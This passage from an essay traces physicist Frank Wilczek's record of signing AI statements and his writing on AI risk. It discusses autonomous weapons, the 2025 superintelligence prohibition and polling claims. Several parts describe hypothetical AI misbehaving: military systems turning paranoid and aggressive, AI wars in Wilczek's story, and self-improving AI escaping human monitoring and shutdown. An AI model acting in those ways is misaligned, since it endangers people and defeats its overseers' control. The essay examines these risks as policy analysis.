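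He doesn't appear to have gone to Puerto Rico. *The Future of AI* (2015), FLI's booklet of participants' biographies, has no entry for him. The booklet omits several people named in the caption to the group photograph, including the writer Sam Harris, but Wilczek is missing from the caption too, and from the lists of speakers, panellists and organisers. FLI is unlikely to have left a Nobel laureate from its own board out of all of these. His absence was not unusual, since Hawking, Rees and Church also signed and are not on the attendance list.

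The research agenda thanks the advisers Brynjolfsson and Rossi by name for valuable feedback, along with about twenty other people. It doesn't name Wilczek, but it also thanks "many others", so he could have sent a comment.

Wilczek is even less likely to have helped choose the grants. FLI promised applicants that the reviewers would be "recognized experts in the relevant fields", which were computer science, law, ethics, economics and policy. The annual report mentions 16 reviewers but doesn't name them. The only publicly named panel member is Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who was then advising Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

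The letter's sentence about civilisation being a product of human intelligence comes, with slightly more cautious wording, from the 2014 op-ed that Wilczek had signed. But Tegmark and Russell had also signed the op-ed, and they wrote the research agenda, where the same sentence appears, so one of them probably carried it over.

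## What has Wilczek written and signed since then?

Wilczek has signed at least two more FLI statements since January 2015. In July 2015 he signed a call to ban autonomous weapons, and in October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. He hasn't published his reasons for signing either one. But he has written and spoken about AI on his own, and the danger he stresses most is military AI.

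### The autonomous weapons letter

Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI, announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* at a conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. FLI helped to organise the letter and collected the signatures. The letter defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". An armed quadcopter that finds and kills people matching a description would count, but a cruise missile would not, nor would a drone whose remote pilot makes every targeting decision.

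The signatories thought such weapons were years away, not decades, and that if any major military power pressed ahead, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, these would need no costly or scarce materials, so every significant power could mass-produce them cheaply. They expected the weapons to eventually reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group. The signatories acknowledged that using machines could reduce casualties among the owner's soldiers, but thought this would also make it easier to go to war. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

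The low cost of autonomous weapons also counts against the ban. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but they would have much less to look for with a quadcopter and the software that picks its targets. The signatories anticipated this objection and argued that treaties had successfully prohibited chemical and biological weapons, which are also easier to make than nuclear ones. However, they did not define "offensive" or "meaningful", or answer a question Russell and Tegmark had raised in their research agenda six months earlier, which was whether anyone could define such a ban precisely enough to enforce it.

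The number of signatures grew quickly. On 29 July, Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed. A copy of the letter on the news site Portside, *Autonomous Weapons* (2015), has 15,178 signatures, and Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban, later reported 20,171. Researchers made up about 15 per cent of each of the last two totals. By May 2026, FLI's count had reached 34,378.

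Portside's copy of the open letter lists Wilczek fifth among the "other endorsers", after Hawking, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Tallinn. Gizmodo's *Leading Experts Sign an Open Letter Calling For a Ban On AI Weapons* also named him. Stop Killer Robots left him out of its selection of notable signatories, so his absence from a short list of signatories is weak evidence that he didn't sign.

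### His own worry about military AI

Wilczek described the danger differently in *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), his answer to the online magazine Edge's question about machines that think. He began with David Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions, which he took to mean that incentives, not abstract logic, drive behaviour. He argued that a military machine has to be alert to threats and good at fighting them, and that if these qualities go even slightly wrong, they turn into paranoia and aggression. Researchers might then find they had made possible armies of "powerful, clever, vicious paranoiacs". He thought this the most plausible way for powerful AI to go wrong, partly because armed forces have vast resources and feel compelled to compete.

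A small error rate matters so much because real attacks are rare. Suppose a drone examines a million objects, one of which is an attacker, and mistakes one harmless object in 10,000 for a threat. It will fire on about a hundred harmless objects for every attacker. Designers who are afraid of missing an attack will make the drone more sensitive, which adds false alarms. If the other side has similar machines, each mistaken shot is a real attack for them to respond to.

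The weapons letter is mostly about machines that do what a terrorist or dictator wants, whereas Wilczek was worried about machines that don't do what their designers want. An effective ban would deal with both dangers. More reliable engineering would help with the one that worried Wilczek, but it would also make a dictator's drones more effective.

Wilczek returned to the subject in *Reality Bytes* (2015), a short story that first appeared in Time and that FLI republished on 6 November 2015. It is a history of three future "AI wars". In the second, the great powers' robot forces are superintelligent and paranoid, and suspicions of weather manipulation set off a world war. The narrator says people had been wrong to fear that a superintelligence would target humanity: "For what do humans offer, that super AI would want?"

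Tegmark later in effect replied that when people flood an anthill to build a dam, the ants die even though the people want nothing from them. But the narrator's opinion may not be Wilczek's, because the history comes from the trailer for a virtual-reality game, and the time traveller who brought it back is warning people about addiction to virtual reality.

In a note below the story, FLI calls Wilczek a member of its "Science Advisory Board". This dated statement from the institute itself is better evidence of his membership than the later lists on Wikipedia.

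### Are machine minds alien?

The op-ed that Wilczek signed in 2014 compared superhuman AI to an approaching alien civilisation. In his answer to Edge, he wrote that AI "is not the product of an alien invasion" but of a particular human culture, whose values it reflects. The emphasis is very different, but the two passages don't quite contradict each other, since the op-ed's comparison was about people's failure to prepare, not about what machine minds would be like. Human origins don't guarantee safety, since the paranoid soldiers in Wilczek's own example are dangerous because of values that people gave them.

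He set out the underlying argument in "The Unity of Intelligence", his chapter in *Possible Minds* (Brockman, 2019), a collection of 25 essays on AI. He asked whether an AI could be conscious, creative or evil, and answered that it would be very surprising if it could not be all three. He argued from the premises that the human mind emerges from matter and that matter is what physics describes. If both are true, engineers could in principle reproduce everything that happens in a brain. He concluded that natural intelligence is "a special case of artificial intelligence".

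To support the first premise, he noted that neuroscientists have never needed anything beyond physical events to explain what they observe. For the second, he noted that physicists protect delicate experiments from stray magnetic fields and the vibrations of passing cars, but have never had to allow for what people nearby are thinking.

This is a fuller version of the op-ed's argument from physics, but the conclusion about consciousness is less secure. Wilczek argued that a machine that reproduced everything observable about a person would give him exactly as much reason to call it conscious as another human being does. That follows only if observable behaviour is the right test of consciousness. The argument also has little bearing on AI systems that are not copies of brains.

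The chapter then compares machines with brains. Processors perform about 10 billion operations a second, while people can distinguish only about 40 images a second. Wilczek called this a difference of close to a billion times, though 10 billion divided by 40 is 250 million. Even the smaller figure overstates the machines' advantage, because a brain has billions of neurons working at once. Machines also don't tire or die, and can take new parts such as an ultraviolet camera. But brains repair themselves, have far more connections, and tune those connections through experience. He thought the machines' advantages were permanent and the brain's temporary, and guessed that engineering would catch up after many decades but within a few centuries.

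In *Ecology of Intelligence*, a talk published by Edge, Wilczek (2019) drew a fairly hopeful conclusion from this. He expected a long period in which people and many kinds of machine would live together and learn morality by dealing with each other. He thought it misguided to try to program morality, and inappropriate to talk about AI as "us versus them". But he again worried about military demand for AI, because the goals of military systems could easily go awry.

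His hope depends on having enough time. People can learn from experience only if they survive their early mistakes, and FLI's founders fear that a mistake with superintelligence might be impossible to correct. Wilczek seems to have accepted that time matters, since he said that machines would "fortunately" need decades, if not centuries, to overtake people. That forecast now looks much too slow. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reported that in July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research".

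Wilczek was also calmer than FLI about the possibility of humans losing control. He expected "cyborgs and superminds" to lead the next stage of evolution. His chapter ends with a superhuman character from an Olaf Stapledon novel who likens *Homo sapiens* to Archaeopteryx, the feathered dinosaur often described as a link to modern birds. Wilczek called Archaeopteryx a noble creature and "a bridge to greater ones". The next chapter, by Tegmark, is titled "Let's Aspire to More Than Making Ourselves Obsolete". The book's editor, John Brockman, wrote that both men believed the future would benefit immensely from AI if people could avoid being sidelined. Tegmark argues this, but Wilczek's chapter doesn't include that condition.

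In a newspaper column of February 2018, Wilczek imagined superior minds that would leave everyone alone. According to Rough Type's *AI*, a blog post by the writer Nicholas Carr, he reasoned from the speed of light. Light travels about three centimetres in the ten-billionth of a second that a 10-gigahertz processor takes for each step, so a mind that thinks quickly and keeps its parts synchronised would have to stay small. The most advanced civilisations might therefore turn inward, which would explain why astronomers haven't found them. The argument limits the size of one fast mind, but it doesn't prevent that mind from copying itself or sending out slower machines.

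### From research to prohibition

FLI released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Its website now dates the Statement 22 September 2025 and the press release 27 March 2026, but its October 2025 newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, confirms the October date. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it as well.

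*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, a press release (Hardin, 2026), lists Wilczek among the Nobel laureates who signed the call. The others listed are the astrophysicist John Mather, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 Peace Prize. FLI quoted thirteen people in the release, but not Wilczek.

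Nolan (2025) counted more than 1,000 signatories on the first morning in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs*. FLI had almost 65,000 signatories by the end of the month. The total has since reached 134,015, according to the index of open letters beside the signatory list for FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016).

The table shows how requests changed across the statements that FLI organised or hosted, and whether Wilczek is recorded as signing each one. "Not found" means no source lists him as a signatory, not that he refused to sign.

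| Date | Request | Wilczek |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Signed |
| July 2015 | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Signed |
| 2017 | Adherence to the 23 Asilomar principles for AI research and development | Not found |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Not found |
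| October 2025 | A prohibition on superintelligence until both conditions are met | Signed |
| March 2026 | AI that serves people and doesn't replace them | Not found |

In January 2015 the research was supposed to go on alongside development, but under the Statement, development would have to wait until the research had succeeded and the public had agreed. FLI's language changed before its main demand did. In *Possible Minds*, Tegmark called the January 2015 letter vague and said that the Asilomar principles "had real teeth" because they explicitly mention superintelligence and existential risk. But FLI didn't ask anyone to stop training larger models until 2023.

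Wilczek signed both the mildest and the most demanding of these requests, but this doesn't show that his opinions changed as FLI's did. His 2019 forecast doesn't fit well with the press release's claim that leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years. He may have revised the forecast, or he may favour a prohibition even if the danger is distant.

His later columns don't settle the matter. Wilczek's *Publications in the Wall Street Journal* lists his columns up to March 2025, including two from October 2024 for the South China Morning Post, "From physics to mind: where AI really came from" and "A Beautiful, Artificial Mind". Both appeared a year before the Statement. I found no column or interview from 2023 to 2026 in which he discusses FLI's demands.

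### The dispute over the Statement

Russell defended the Statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In his view it only asks for proper safeguards on a technology whose own developers see a real risk that it will wipe out humanity. His description fits the condition about scientific consensus. But the Statement does use the word "prohibition", and under its other condition a superintelligence would still be illegal if the public didn't want it, even if every scientist considered it safe. This demand for democratic consent needs its own defence, which Anthony Aguirre supplied when he complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether it agreed.

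Other supporters argued that people would lose little under a prohibition. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and thought that controllable tools could deliver AI's benefits more reliably. The loss would depend on whether such tools could do as much as a superintelligence, for example in medicine, and the press release contains no evidence on this.

Nolan quoted only supporters, but she also reported the main reason for doubt, which is that experts disagree about when, or whether, superintelligence will arrive. Some question whether current technology can produce it. This is a weak objection to a prohibition, since banning something impossible would do little harm. It would be stronger if the ban also stopped useful systems that fall short of superintelligence, and the Statement doesn't specify where the line is. It also doesn't specify who would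 decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how they could reach one while nobody was allowed to build superintelligence.

FLI published a poll of American adults alongside the Statement. Sixty-four per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development. Tegmark summarised the results as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently subtracted the 5 per cent from 100, which counts everyone who was undecided or wanted only modest regulation as an opponent of the race. The 64 per cent figure is a better measure of support for the Statement, and is still a clear majority.

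### Other occasions

There is little evidence about whether Wilczek signed the remaining statements. His signature has not turned up on the 2023 pause letter, the Asilomar principles or the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The pause letter has 31,810 signatures, and a blog's copy of the names, Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), includes another MIT physicist, Pablo Jarillo-Herrero. FLI's site dates the Pro-Human AI Declaration 24 March 2026, although the institute had announced it on 4 March.

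In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit separate from FLI, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No evidence has turned up that Wilczek signed it.

The Rome Declaration of 16 July 2026 is closer to Wilczek's concerns. It came out of a meeting near Rome attended by more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates in physics. They called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the command and launch systems for nuclear weapons. They also wanted to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement unless people could monitor and stop them. Clarke's report names the physics laureate Brian Schmidt as a participant but doesn't mention Wilczek, and there is no other evidence that Wilczek attended.
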